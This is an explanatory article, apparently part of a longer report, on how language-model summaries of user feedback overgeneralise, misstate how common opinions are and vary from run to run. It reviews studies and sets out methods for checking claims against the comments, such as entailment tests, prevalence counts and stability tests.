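Peters and Chin-Yee report that the odds of a broad conclusion were 39 times as high in Llama 3.3's summaries as in the abstracts. Odds exaggerate the difference when the percentages are high. In the table, the summaries had broad conclusions about four and a half times as often. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the originals, so language models don't inevitably add broad conclusions.

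Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. They also suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

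Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The specialists' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'.

Changes of tense matter less in summaries of user feedback than in summaries of research. Researchers report results in the past tense partly to limit them to the people they studied, so changing "reduced" to "reduces" can alter the meaning. But a user who writes "search is slow" has already used the present tense. Changes from quantified to generic statements are more relevant, and they were the most frequent kind of change in the study. "Users find search slow" is generic in the same way as "parental warmth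 is protective". It extends the claim from the people who commented to everyone who uses the product, which is risky when unhappy users are more likely to comment.

In one version of their experiment, Belem and colleagues asked models to include only points that appeared in more than one document. When they checked summaries of two news articles by hand, about 60% to 67% of the errors were points that only one of the articles contained. These errors more closely resemble reporting one person's remark as a shared opinion. The models either failed to compare the articles or did not follow the instruction.

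In *Topic-Aware Summarization of Lived Health Care Experiences* (2026), University of Pittsburgh researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to summarise 50 recorded stories by African American patients, caregivers and health workers. The model summarised what each story contained about a topic, then combined these summaries into one. One combined summary stated that "Many participants expressed the importance of compassion, patience, and affection" towards the people they cared for, but only one participant had done so.

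GPT-4 Turbo rated the topic summaries as free from fabrication, and two experts who assessed four of them largely agreed. The experts commented on the false "many" but apparently did not consider it fabrication, presumably because somebody had expressed the opinion. A company that tests its summaries only for invented content could therefore get an excellent result and still mislead its managers about how common a complaint is.

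GPT-4 Turbo had also compared the topic summaries only with the summaries of individual stories, so it could have missed errors from the first step. For example, the transcription software turned "30 pills" into "30 kilos", and a later summary could repeat that mistake while still matching its immediate source.

The stories lasted up to 20 minutes, and their transcripts averaged around 90 times the length of a comment in SAP's tutorial survey. Shorter comments might make it easier for a model to keep track of who wrote what, but there are usually far more of them. The study shows that a model can use false quantity words with real accounts, but it does not report how often this happened.

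### Error rates on summarisation tests

For newer models, some of the most detailed figures come from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. In November 2025, it published results from a test on more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine, sport and technology. Vectara instructed each model to use only the information in the article and not to infer anything, then used its own detection software to check whether the summary was consistent with the article.

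| Model | Summaries judged to contain a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 | Over 10% each |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro had just come out and was among the strongest models at reasoning, but it did much worse than the small, cheap Flash-Lite, so a company can't assume that the most capable model will write the most faithful summaries. These figures are a year old and don't cover models released in 2026.

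The percentages refer to whole summaries, so they are not comparable with Belem and colleagues' rates for individual bullet points. If a summary makes ten separate claims and each has a 1% chance of being unsupported, about 10% of summaries will contain at least one unsupported claim. Under the same assumptions, a rate of 13.6% for summaries would mean that about 1.5% of claims are unsupported. Longer and more complex articles had higher rates.

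Each article in Vectara's test was a single text, so a model rarely had to work out how many people shared an opinion. A model with a low score could still write "users want a calendar view" based on one comment. The length of the source texts may be more relevant to user feedback, since several thousand comments can easily exceed 32,000 tokens.

King and Hopson tested more recent models but did not calculate an error rate. The chatbots reproduced most of the survey's main statistics correctly but were less reliable on written comments and on differences between groups of patients. ChatGPT, for example, reported poorer care for several groups, including people with learning disabilities, for whom the survey did not clearly support the claim. The study is too small to rank the models, since each chatbot answered each of three questions only once, but it shows that chatbots still made unsupported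 generalisations in mid-2026.

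## How a claim is checked against the comments

SAP's team checked its first summaries by looking for each statement in the comments by hand, which was too slow. Software can do much of this work in four steps:

1. Split the summary into single claims.
2. Find the comments that might support each claim.
3. Test whether each of those comments does support it.
4. Count the ones that do.

### Splitting the summary

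People who judge a whole summary at once tend to accept it despite one unsupported sentence. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful to their source. One unsupported sentence should make a summary unfaithful, but in two of the collections people's verdicts were closer to an average over the sentences. The evidence from the other two was weaker. Some summaries that people had marked as faithful contained a sentence that all five language models used as checkers rejected. An annotator reviewed 78 such sentences and agreed with the models about 61 of them.

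Splitting can also introduce errors, because a claim may lose its context. Of the ten comments on the expenses app, three call it hard to use, but only one of those mentions a phone. If the program shortens a summary's claim that "the app is hard to use on phones" to "the app is hard to use", the number of supporting comments rises from one to three. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose that missing context matters if restoring it would change the verdict.

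They also point out that splitting has no clear stopping point. A sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York eventually yields the claim "California exists", and earlier studies suggest that ever smaller claims do not reliably improve checking. For user feedback, a sensible unit is one opinion about one feature, with any condition attached. Metropolitansky and Larson's program, Claimify, sets aside sentences whose meaning it cannot determine from the context. A company should probably treat such a sentence as a fault in the summary, since a manager couldn't interpret it either.

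Quantity words such as "most" need a separate check. A single comment can't show that "most users find search slow", because it describes only one person's experience. The program should test "search is slow" against each comment, count the matches, and then check whether the count supports "most".

### Finding and testing the comments

With ten claims and 500 comments, a program can test all 5,000 pairs. For larger collections, it can first search for comments similar in meaning to each claim. The search has to return every relevant comment, because if it returns only the ten best matches, the count can never exceed ten.

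A comment can be similar to a claim and still contradict it. *FactSim* (Anghinoni and Sanchez, 2026) presents a measure for review summaries that compares claims by similarity and gives similar claims high scores even when one of them is negated. This helps find comments on the same point. However, the comment "I expected the update to delete my drafts, but it didn't" would also match the claim that the update deleted drafts.

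The third step therefore tests whether the comment entails the claim, meaning that if the comment is true, the claim must be true too. "Search takes ten seconds to find an invoice" more or less entails "search is slow", but not the reverse. The test can use a classifier, a fairly small model trained on many labelled pairs of texts, which gives a probability of entailment. It can instead use a second language model, prompted with the comment, the claim and an instruction to decide whether the comment entails the claim.

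Classifiers are cheaper, but large language models are often more accurate. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims by hand according to whether the source text entailed them. GPT-4o's labels differed from theirs on five claims, and a classifier's differed on 12 or 32, depending on its setup.

### Why one supporting comment is not enough

Many tests pass a claim if at least one source text supports it. This is reasonable for a news article but a weak standard for a claim about users in general. "Users want a calendar view" would pass even if only one person in 500 had asked for it.

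The share of claims that count as supported can depend heavily on how much support is required. *Hierarchical Indexing for Retrieval-Augmented Opinion Summarization* (2024) describes HIRO, a system that groups similar review sentences and has a language model summarise them. In its best version, 91.8% of summary sentences had support from at least one sentence in the evidence, but only 28.4% had support from at least half of the evidence.

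Malon replaced the pass mark with a count. For a summary of *n* claims and a set of *m* comments,

prevalence = (1 ÷ (*m* × *n*)) × Σ (*t* × *r* × *s*)

where the sum runs over the claims and *s* is the number of comments that support a claim. The other two terms are corrections, each equal to 0 or 1. *t* is 0 if the claim is trivial, meaning that it follows from "I bought this product". *r* is 0 if an earlier claim in the summary already implies this one. (Malon scored whole sentences, but the formula works in the same way for single claims.)

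Suppose ten people comment on an app and the summary makes three claims:

| Claim | Supporting comments | "At least one" standard |
|---|---|---|
| "The app is slow to load." | 4 | Passes |
| "Users want a calendar view." | 1 | Passes |
| "Some users asked for more training." | 0 | Fails |

Two of the three claims pass the weak standard. The prevalence is (4 + 1 + 0) ÷ (10 × 3) = 5/30, or about 0.17.

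Without the corrections, padding a summary could raise its prevalence score. Adding "Loading takes too long", which repeats the first claim, would raise the score to 9/40, or 0.23. Adding "Commenters have used the app" instead, which all ten comments support, would raise it to 15/40, or 0.38. With the corrections, either addition lowers the score to 5/40, or 0.13.

The correction for repeats depends on the order of the claims. Suppose four of ten people call search slow, and one of the four writes that it takes ten seconds. If the summary states first that search is slow and then that it takes ten seconds, the prevalence is (4 + 1) ÷ 20 = 0.25. If the order is reversed, the general claim counts as a repeat and scores zero, so the prevalence is 1/20, or 0.05. The average also doesn't show which claim failed, since three claims with two, two and one supporting comments would score 5/30 as well.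 The separate counts are more useful than the overall score for checking a report.

### What Malon found about human summaries

Malon's 2023 study tested summarisers from before ChatGPT and used Amazon products with eight reviews each. Three crowdworkers judged whether each review mostly supported each sentence of a human-written summary, and the majority decided. Individual judgments matched the majority 92% of the time. At most one of three people can be outvoted on a yes-or-no question, so the workers must have disagreed about roughly 23% of the pairs of reviews and summary sentences.

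Malon compared automatic checkers with these verdicts using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported pairs that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported pairs that it rejects. Guessing scores 0.50. Counting shared words scored 0.65, and the best checker, an entailment classifier, scored 0.80. The classifier did best when it accepted any pair with a probability of entailment above 4%, so the workers evidently accepted much looser support than strict logic requires.

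That classifier then scored three kinds of summary. The last column shows the average number of reviews the classifier counted as supporting each sentence, which is the prevalence multiplied by eight.

| Summary | Prevalence | Reviews out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 0.47 | 3.8 |
| Written by people | 0.22 to 0.24 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Random extracts | 0.18 to 0.19 | 1.4 to 1.5 |

The greedy selection repeatedly added the review sentence with the most support, skipping trivial sentences and repeats, until it was about as long as a human summary. Its score is probably somewhat inflated because the same classifier chose and scored the sentences, so a sentence whose support it overestimated was more likely to be included. This bias seems unlikely to explain all of the twofold gap.

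Researchers often treat human summaries as a gold standard and score a model by how closely it matches them. These results suggest that people are not very good at identifying common opinions, even from eight reviews. Malon argues that nobody can remember and weigh all the opinions in a large set, so the problem should be worse with hundreds of comments. People are more useful for checking one claim against one comment, because they don't have to remember the other comments, although they will still disagree about some pairs.

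Prevalence also doesn't measure how specific a summary is. The top-scoring greedy summary, for a camera handle, included "It looks good and is built solid", which could describe thousands of products. HIRO's developers therefore subtracted half of a summary's "genericness", a measure of how well its sentences would also fit other hotels or products, from its prevalence score. On sets of 100 hotel reviews, with scores out of 100, human summaries and HIRO's both had a prevalence of 44. Genericness was 50 for the human summaries and 29 for HIRO's, which gave adjusted scores of 19 and 30.

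At SAP, praise is mostly generic and complaints are mostly specific. Under this adjustment, "Users like the product" would lose points because it fits many products, while a sentence about an error code would not. A model trained to maximise the adjusted score might therefore learn to favour complaints.

### How reliable the checkers are

Small error rates matter when a program counts rare opinions. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 20% of the comments that don't support a claim. If none of 500 comments mentions training, the checker will still count about 100 as requests for more training. Even a 3% false acceptance rate would produce 15, enough to make "some users asked for more training" look well founded.

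A company can correct for this if people first label a sample of comments to estimate the two rates:

true share = (measured share − false acceptance rate) ÷ (correct acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

If the checker correctly marks 80% of the comments that support a claim and wrongly marks 20% of those that don't, a measured share of 35% implies a true share of 25%. The correction improves the count but doesn't identify which comments the checker got wrong.

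*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested automatic checkers on difficult material. It used ten language models' summaries of 66 short passages, chosen because five checkers had disagreed most often about their summaries. Human annotators marked the unsupported parts. Twelve checkers had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%, close to guessing.

Since the test deliberately left out easy cases, checkers should do better on ordinary summaries. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the best method reached 83% to 85% on each of three other collections, compared with 69% on FaithBench. They raised the FaithBench figure to 84% by showing the checker nine other summaries of the same passage with human annotations. A company with new comments every quarter wouldn't have annotated summaries of those comments, but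 examples from earlier quarters might help. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifying the Verifiers* that a few worked examples in the prompt improved eleven of the twelve language models they tested.

Splitting a summary into claims did not always make the checkers more accurate. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o averaged 73% when it checked claims and about 77% when it checked whole summaries, although the prompts also differed. But a verdict on a whole summary doesn't show which claim to delete or how many are unsupported.

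FaithBench's annotators labelled some additions "benign" because they were true or reasonable, even though the passage did not contain them. Such an addition would do more harm in a summary of feedback, because it would attribute to the commenters an opinion none of them expressed.

Newer models score much higher on some tests. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), seven models checked claims about legal texts, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. The models were worse at detecting that a text contained no evidence for a claim than at detecting a contradiction. This weakness matters for user feedback because most comments are unrelated to any given claim.

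The human labels used to grade checkers contain mistakes too. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 test items and judged 9% to be ambiguous and 7% to be mislabelled. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of the checkers. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the original human label. Two human judges sided with the models in 71% of these cases in one collection and 87% in another. But the judges were two of the paper's authors and had read the models' explanations first, and a fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong.

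Language models can also give very different results when checking the same summaries. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged hallucinations in none of 1,000 summaries by a small model, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged them in 25.5%. A comparison with human ratings suggested that GPT-5.2 was too lenient. An error rate for feedback summaries therefore means little unless the company names the checker and has tested it on the company's own comments.

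### Implied meaning and sarcasm

Users often leave their main point unstated. Someone who writes "I've gone back to my spreadsheet" is probably unhappy with the app but doesn't say so. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on four standard collections of entailment examples and tested them on explicit and implied meanings. All four classifiers recognised more than 90% of the explicit meanings, but three recognised only 50% to 53% of the implied ones, and the fourth recognised 71%.

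The standard collections contain few implied meanings, so the classifiers had little chance to learn them. Classifiers trained on Havaldar and colleagues' own examples did better. The study used an older model, and a large 2026 model would probably interpret the spreadsheet comment correctly. But a company using a classifier like the ones they tested would undercount complaints that users only hint at.

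Havaldar and colleagues count figurative language as implied meaning, so sarcasm probably causes similar problems. It may also make a comment appear to support the wrong claim. For example, a checker that takes "great" literally could treat the complaint "Great, another update that logs me out" as praise for the update.

### Quantity words and rare reports

Once the program has a count, it can check a quantity word such as "most", but only against a stated baseline. Suppose 150 of 500 commenters mention search and 90 of them call it slow. "Most people who mentioned search found it slow" is true (90 of 150, or 60%), but "Most commenters found search slow" is false (90 of 500, or 18%). "Many" and "some" have no fixed meaning, so a company would have to define them or print the number instead. This check is useful because *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists changes of quantity among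 the subtle distortions that model-written summaries often contain.

Some claims need only one supporting comment. The claim that one commenter reported losing files is true if there is a single genuine report, so "at least one" is the right standard for it. A summary tends to score better on both prevalence and polarity distance if it leaves such a report out.

Malon acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a product catching fire. One remedy is to list the serious risks in advance and test each one against every comment. With a false acceptance rate of 3%, searching 5,000 comments for reports of lost files would produce about 150 false alarms. Somebody could read those in an hour or two, which is worth doing to avoid missing a real case.

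### Comment numbers and exact quotations

Loop and colleagues later asked the model to list the ID number and exact words of the comments behind each part of a summary. They report that this improved the summaries and made them easier to check, because a reviewer could skim short extracts instead of searching through all the comments. When they find no comment to support a statement, they remove the statement or merge it with another. They can use the ID number to look up the full comment if the model has cut an extract too short.

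A simple program can check whether each cited comment number exists and whether the quoted words appear in that comment. Models sometimes paraphrase when they should quote. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), 27% of the "excerpts" that one GPT-4o set-up took from interviews were interpretive summaries, not direct quotations. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) reports that all 21 quotations in a sample appeared word for word in the data. But a random sample of that size would have about a 5% chance of containing no false quotations even if 13% of all the quotations were false. An exact search can check every quotation instead of a sample.

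A comment can be real and on topic but still not support the claim it is cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with research reports that language models had written from web pages. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

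Those figures may somewhat understate support, because the checker counted uncertain cases as unsupported and applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Web research is also a different task from summarising comments that are already in the prompt. But when Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the models searched more and support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. If the number of sources caused the decline, a summary of thousands of comments could have the same problem.

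Two of the errors from the expenses app would pass a check for exact wording. A model could cite both original comments for the merged claim about search and the May update, and it could quote the words "the update to delete my drafts" for the claim about lost drafts. To catch these errors, the program has to test the claim against the full text of the cited comments. For a merged claim, at least one comment has to support the connection.

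A model can cite comments accurately and still leave out those that contradict its claim. For example, it could cite three real complaints to support "Users find the app hard to use" and ignore three users who called the app easy. To detect this, a company would have to test both the claim and its opposite against every comment, cited or not.

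## Why the same comments give different summaries

A summary can pass every check against the comments and still differ from the next summary of the same comments. The SAP team noticed changes of style from run to run, but summaries can vary in at least two other ways. Suppose a company summarises the feedback on its expenses app twice:

| What varies | First summary | Second summary |
|---|---|---|
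| Style | "Several users reported slow search." | "Search speed was a recurring complaint." |
| Issues selected | Mentions requests for a calendar view | Leaves them out |
| Emphasis | Opens with search and gives it half the space | Mentions search in the last sentence |

Changes in selection and emphasis matter more than changes in style because they can alter a decision. A manager who reads only the second summary won't consider a calendar view and may rank search last. Loop and colleagues do not report whether SAP's summaries also varied in selection and emphasis.

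### Random sampling and temperature

Some of the variation is deliberate. A program usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, which depend on the temperature setting. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *yᵢ*, then at temperature *T*

probability of token *i* = exp(*yᵢ*/*T*) ÷ Σ exp(*yⱼ*/*T*)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. A lower temperature favours the leading token. If the earlier probabilities for the word after "So long and thanks for" apply at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.5 "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.58 and "that" falls from 0.08 to 0.02. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token.

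Two runs at temperature 1 would produce the same word here only 33% of the time. Every later token depends on that word, so small differences can compound. If two runs have a 1% chance of diverging at each token, they have an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of diverging within 200 tokens. Many divergences only change the phrasing, but one that comes right after "Users also complained about" can change which issue gets into the summary.

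Users can't always turn the temperature down. They can't set it in GPT-5, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

### Differences that remain at temperature zero

Given the same input, a model at temperature zero often writes different text each time, though in theory it shouldn't. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation in ChatGPT's code but did not eliminate it.

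Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Accuracy still differed by up to 15% between the best and worst runs. The wording varied much more than the answers. On European history questions, for example, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for 81% of questions but used identical wording for only 9%. Longer outputs were less stable, which suggests that summaries would vary too. These models are now old, but one cause of the variation is the software that runs a model.

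Horace He explained this cause in September 2025, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of additions can matter. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can produce slightly different token scores at different times. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher.

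He tested this by giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens there were 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two texts picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

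Adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size fixes this. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same method to SGLang, a program for running language models. A company that runs its own model can use such software, but a customer of a commercial service depends on the provider. The hardware also has to stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can change a model's output, especially if the model reasons at length before it answers.

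### Order, prompt wording and model updates

Sampling and rounding cause run-to-run variation in the strict sense, because the comments, the prompt and the model all stay the same. Other causes involve a change to the input or the model:

| Cause | What changes | Run-to-run variation in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The tokens picked | Yes |
| Numerical differences | Rounding on the server | Yes |
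| Order of comments | The arrangement of the input | No |
| Prompt wording | The instruction | No |
| Model update | The model | No |

A company can easily mistake one kind for the other, because its database may export the comments in a different order each time, or its provider may update a model without changing the model's name.

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested whether the order of articles affects their summary. The study used 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, with one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash was instructed to represent all sides fairly and summarised each set in all six possible orders. An article's similarity in meaning to the summary scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher when the article came first than when it came second or third. Position explained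 about 4% to 7% of the variation in these scores and had no significant effect on word overlap or factual consistency.

By contrast, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that order had no meaningful effect when models summarised large sets of short public opinions. One opinion among hundreds may have little influence wherever it appears, and a random order spreads each side's opinions through the prompt. Order could still matter when comments are sorted by date or star rating.

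Rewording a prompt can change a model's output more than running the same prompt again. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* collected repeated numerical ratings from models at temperature 0.7. Results from the odd-numbered and even-numbered repeats correlated at 0.98, but those from differently worded prompts correlated at only 0.53 on average. Ratings are simpler than summaries, but *Incorporating Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research* also found that prompting made a considerable difference when ChatGPT identified themes in medical students' reflections. The amount of instruction had the largest effect.

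Evidence on model updates is more indirect. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* compared GPT-4o's original answers to a set of questions with three later runs. The later runs scored 0.970 to 0.976 for similarity to one another but only 0.928 to 0.945 for similarity to the originals. An update could have caused this, but so could another change between the two dates. Companies should at least record which version they used. Researchers often don't. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment*, a review of studies that used models to assess language learners, found that 27% of the studies left out the version and 60% did not fully document their prompts.

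### A task with many acceptable answers

Sampling and rounding can make two runs diverge. The divergence often affects the content of a summary because a request for the main issues in 500 comments has many reasonable answers. If a question has one clear answer, a model can phrase it in different ways and still give the same answer.

Suppose the comments contain twelve equally important issues and each summary covers five of them, chosen at random. Each issue in the first summary has a 5/12 chance of appearing in the second, so the two summaries share about two issues (25/12) on average. Neither summary is wrong, but a manager could set different priorities depending on which one they read.

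Setting the temperature to zero would not solve this problem. Even if it made every run identical, the choice of five issues would still be arbitrary, and a few new comments next quarter might change it. A better prompt would include a rule for choosing issues, such as ranking them by how many people raised each one.

Some evidence supports this explanation. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), researchers asked a DeepSeek model the same 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times. Answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.92 for the factual question of how to cite the paper. No single run stood out, so the differences came mainly from the type of question.

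Recent models can also be fairly consistent when the range of acceptable answers is narrower. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* asked each of three models 150 questions about respiratory health twice. The two answers to a question were clinically consistent 94% of the time for ChatGPT-5.5, 89% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85% for Grok 4.1. Outright contradictions were rare, at one to five per model.

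### Studies that repeated the analysis

The most relevant measurements come from Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*. They gave eight models short summaries of 100 customer-support records and asked for the top five reasons for feedback, the top three pain points and the top feature requests. They requested ten runs of each question from each model. To compare two runs, they paired up themes whose names were similar in meaning and calculated

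theme churn = 1 − 2*M* ÷ (*K*₁ + *K*₂)

where *M* is the number of matched pairs and *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of themes in the two runs. Identical lists score 0, lists with nothing in common score 1, and two lists of five that share two themes score 0.6.

They also measured how much the reported number of records changed when a theme appeared in both runs. This volume disagreement is the difference between the two counts divided by the larger one, so counts of 20 and 18 give 0.10. These are the results for the five models that returned enough valid answers:

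| Model | Theme churn | Volume disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The selection of themes therefore varied much more than the counts. Picking five of twelve equally important issues at random would give a churn of about 0.58, and all five models had higher churn than that.

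However, much of the churn may come from differences in how themes are named. "Slow search" and "Search performance" are probably the same complaint, but they could count as different under a strict matching rule. In a second set of runs with Claude Fable 5 on the same 100 records, churn was 0.36 with a loose rule, 0.55 with the standard rule and 0.81 with a strict one. So the standard figures probably include some differences in style and in how the same complaints were divided into themes. Even a churn of 0.36 would mean that two lists of five themes shared only about three.

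With 1,000 records, the same model's churn was 0.62 under the standard rule, and no themes matched in 24 of 135 pairs of runs. With 5,000 records, churn was 0.73, but that figure is very uncertain because it comes from only three valid runs per question. Claude Opus 4.8 still had a churn of 0.77 on 1,000 records when the prompt asked for consistency by requiring standard labels, non-overlapping themes and a fixed rule for breaking ties.

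A high agreement score can hide this kind of instability. Jain, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, had three models identify themes in one interview transcript six times each. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.91, which by convention counts as almost perfect, but none of its themes appeared in all six runs. Two themes appeared in five runs, and another four appeared in three or four runs.

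These results are hard to reconcile. If a theme appears in five of six runs, only 10 of the 15 pairs of runs (67%) agree about whether it is present. Agreement is even lower for themes that appear in two, three or four runs. Kappa can't normally exceed the observed agreement, so a score of 0.91 must depend on a different way of matching or counting themes. Each run's prompt also contained a different identification number, so this was not strictly a test of run-to-run variation.

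Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026), in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, repeated ordinary summaries on a much larger scale. Three small models each wrote 100 summaries of 96 news, medical and legal documents. The researchers scored every summary from 0 to 1 and defined

stability coefficient = 1 − (highest score − lowest score)

Gemma 3's 100 summaries of one news article had similar scores for how closely they matched a human-written summary in meaning (a coefficient of 0.91). For factual agreement with the article, the best and worst scores were almost at opposite ends of the scale (a coefficient of 0.006).

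This coefficient is deliberately pessimistic because it depends on only two of the 100 summaries, and adding runs can lower it but never raise it. Some of the variation may also come from the program that scored the facts. A high coefficient can also be misleading, because two summaries can get the same score while mentioning different issues. For user feedback, counting how often each claim appears is more informative.

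### How to test a summary for stability

A company can run such a test on its own comments:

1. Generate 20 summaries with the same comments, order, prompt, model and settings.
2. Generate another 20 with the comments in a new random order each time.
3. Split each summary into claims and match those that mean the same thing.
4. Report how many of the 20 summaries in each set contain each claim, and how much space they give it.

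The first set measures only run-to-run variation. If the summaries in the second set differ from one another noticeably more than those in the first, the order of the comments also affects the summaries. The same method can test a new prompt or model if the company changes only one thing at a time.

Matching claims between runs is the difficult part. Suppose one run lists slow search, login errors and a confusing menu, while another lists search performance, login errors and a missing calendar view. The churn is 0.33 if the program matches the two search complaints and 0.67 if it doesn't. People should therefore check a sample of the matches. The program can also use the entailment test to match two claims only if each implies the other.

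Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of how often the model makes a claim. A claim that appears in five of them (25%) could plausibly have a long-run frequency anywhere from about 11% to 47%. A claim that the model makes in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of the twenty.

Keeping only the claims that appear in at least half of the runs, as Jain and colleagues do to find what they call consensus themes, filters out some one-off inventions. But it can also make an arbitrary selection look well founded. If each of six runs picked five of twelve equally important issues at random, about six of the issues would pass by chance. The rule could also remove a genuine report of lost files that appears in only a few runs.

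### Why agreement is not accuracy

The idea that a claim is suspect if it appears in few runs comes from Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*. They reasoned that a model that knows a fact will tend to repeat it, whereas invented details will differ between attempts. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, without giving it a source. For each passage, they generated 20 more versions and asked a model whether each version supported each sentence in the original. Sentences with little support were more likely to be false.

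This worked fairly well. SelfCheckGPT scored 93 out of 100 on a measure of how well a method picks out inaccurate sentences. A random ranking would score 73, because people had judged 73% of the sentences to be at least partly inaccurate. On a harder test, which covered only serious errors and left out passages that were entirely invented, SelfCheckGPT scored 53, against 30 for a random ranking. That score rose to 65 when the checker used a real Wikipedia paragraph instead of the 20 extra passages.

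With user feedback, the original comments are available, so repeated runs are more useful for deciding which claims to check first. A claim that appears in only one run out of 20 may be invented, or it may be a real issue that the model seldom includes. Such a claim is more suspect when it is broad. If most users had asked for more training, we would expect more than one summary in 20 to mention it, but a report from a single user could reasonably appear that rarely.

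Claims that recur across summaries also need checking, because models can make the same mistake every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a model gave the same wrong answer to a science or trivia question in all 15 random samples. They tested a method that detects errors by looking for disagreement between samples. When errors varied between samples, the method rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 82% to 92% of the time, but this fell to 36% to 54% when the model always repeated the error, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

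Larger models made fewer errors that varied between runs, but the number of errors that repeated across runs stayed about the same or rose slightly. These tests used models from 2024. If newer models follow the same pattern, a growing share of their errors will be ones that comparing repeated runs cannot reveal.

A second model can help catch errors that one model makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. But biases in summaries may be more widely shared, since most of the thirteen models that Li and colleagues tested leaned slightly towards negative reviews. If a model gives complaints 75% of the space in every summary when they make up only 60% of the comments, repeated runs will agree on the wrong proportion, and only a comparison with the comments would reveal the error.

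## What changes when comments are sorted and counted first

A company can sort and count the comments before a language model writes the summary, so the model doesn't have to work out how common each opinion is. This also tests the explanations for the failures. If summaries become more proportionate when the prompt includes the correct counts, missing information about frequency was part of the cause, and any remaining failures must have another cause.

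### SAP's later procedure

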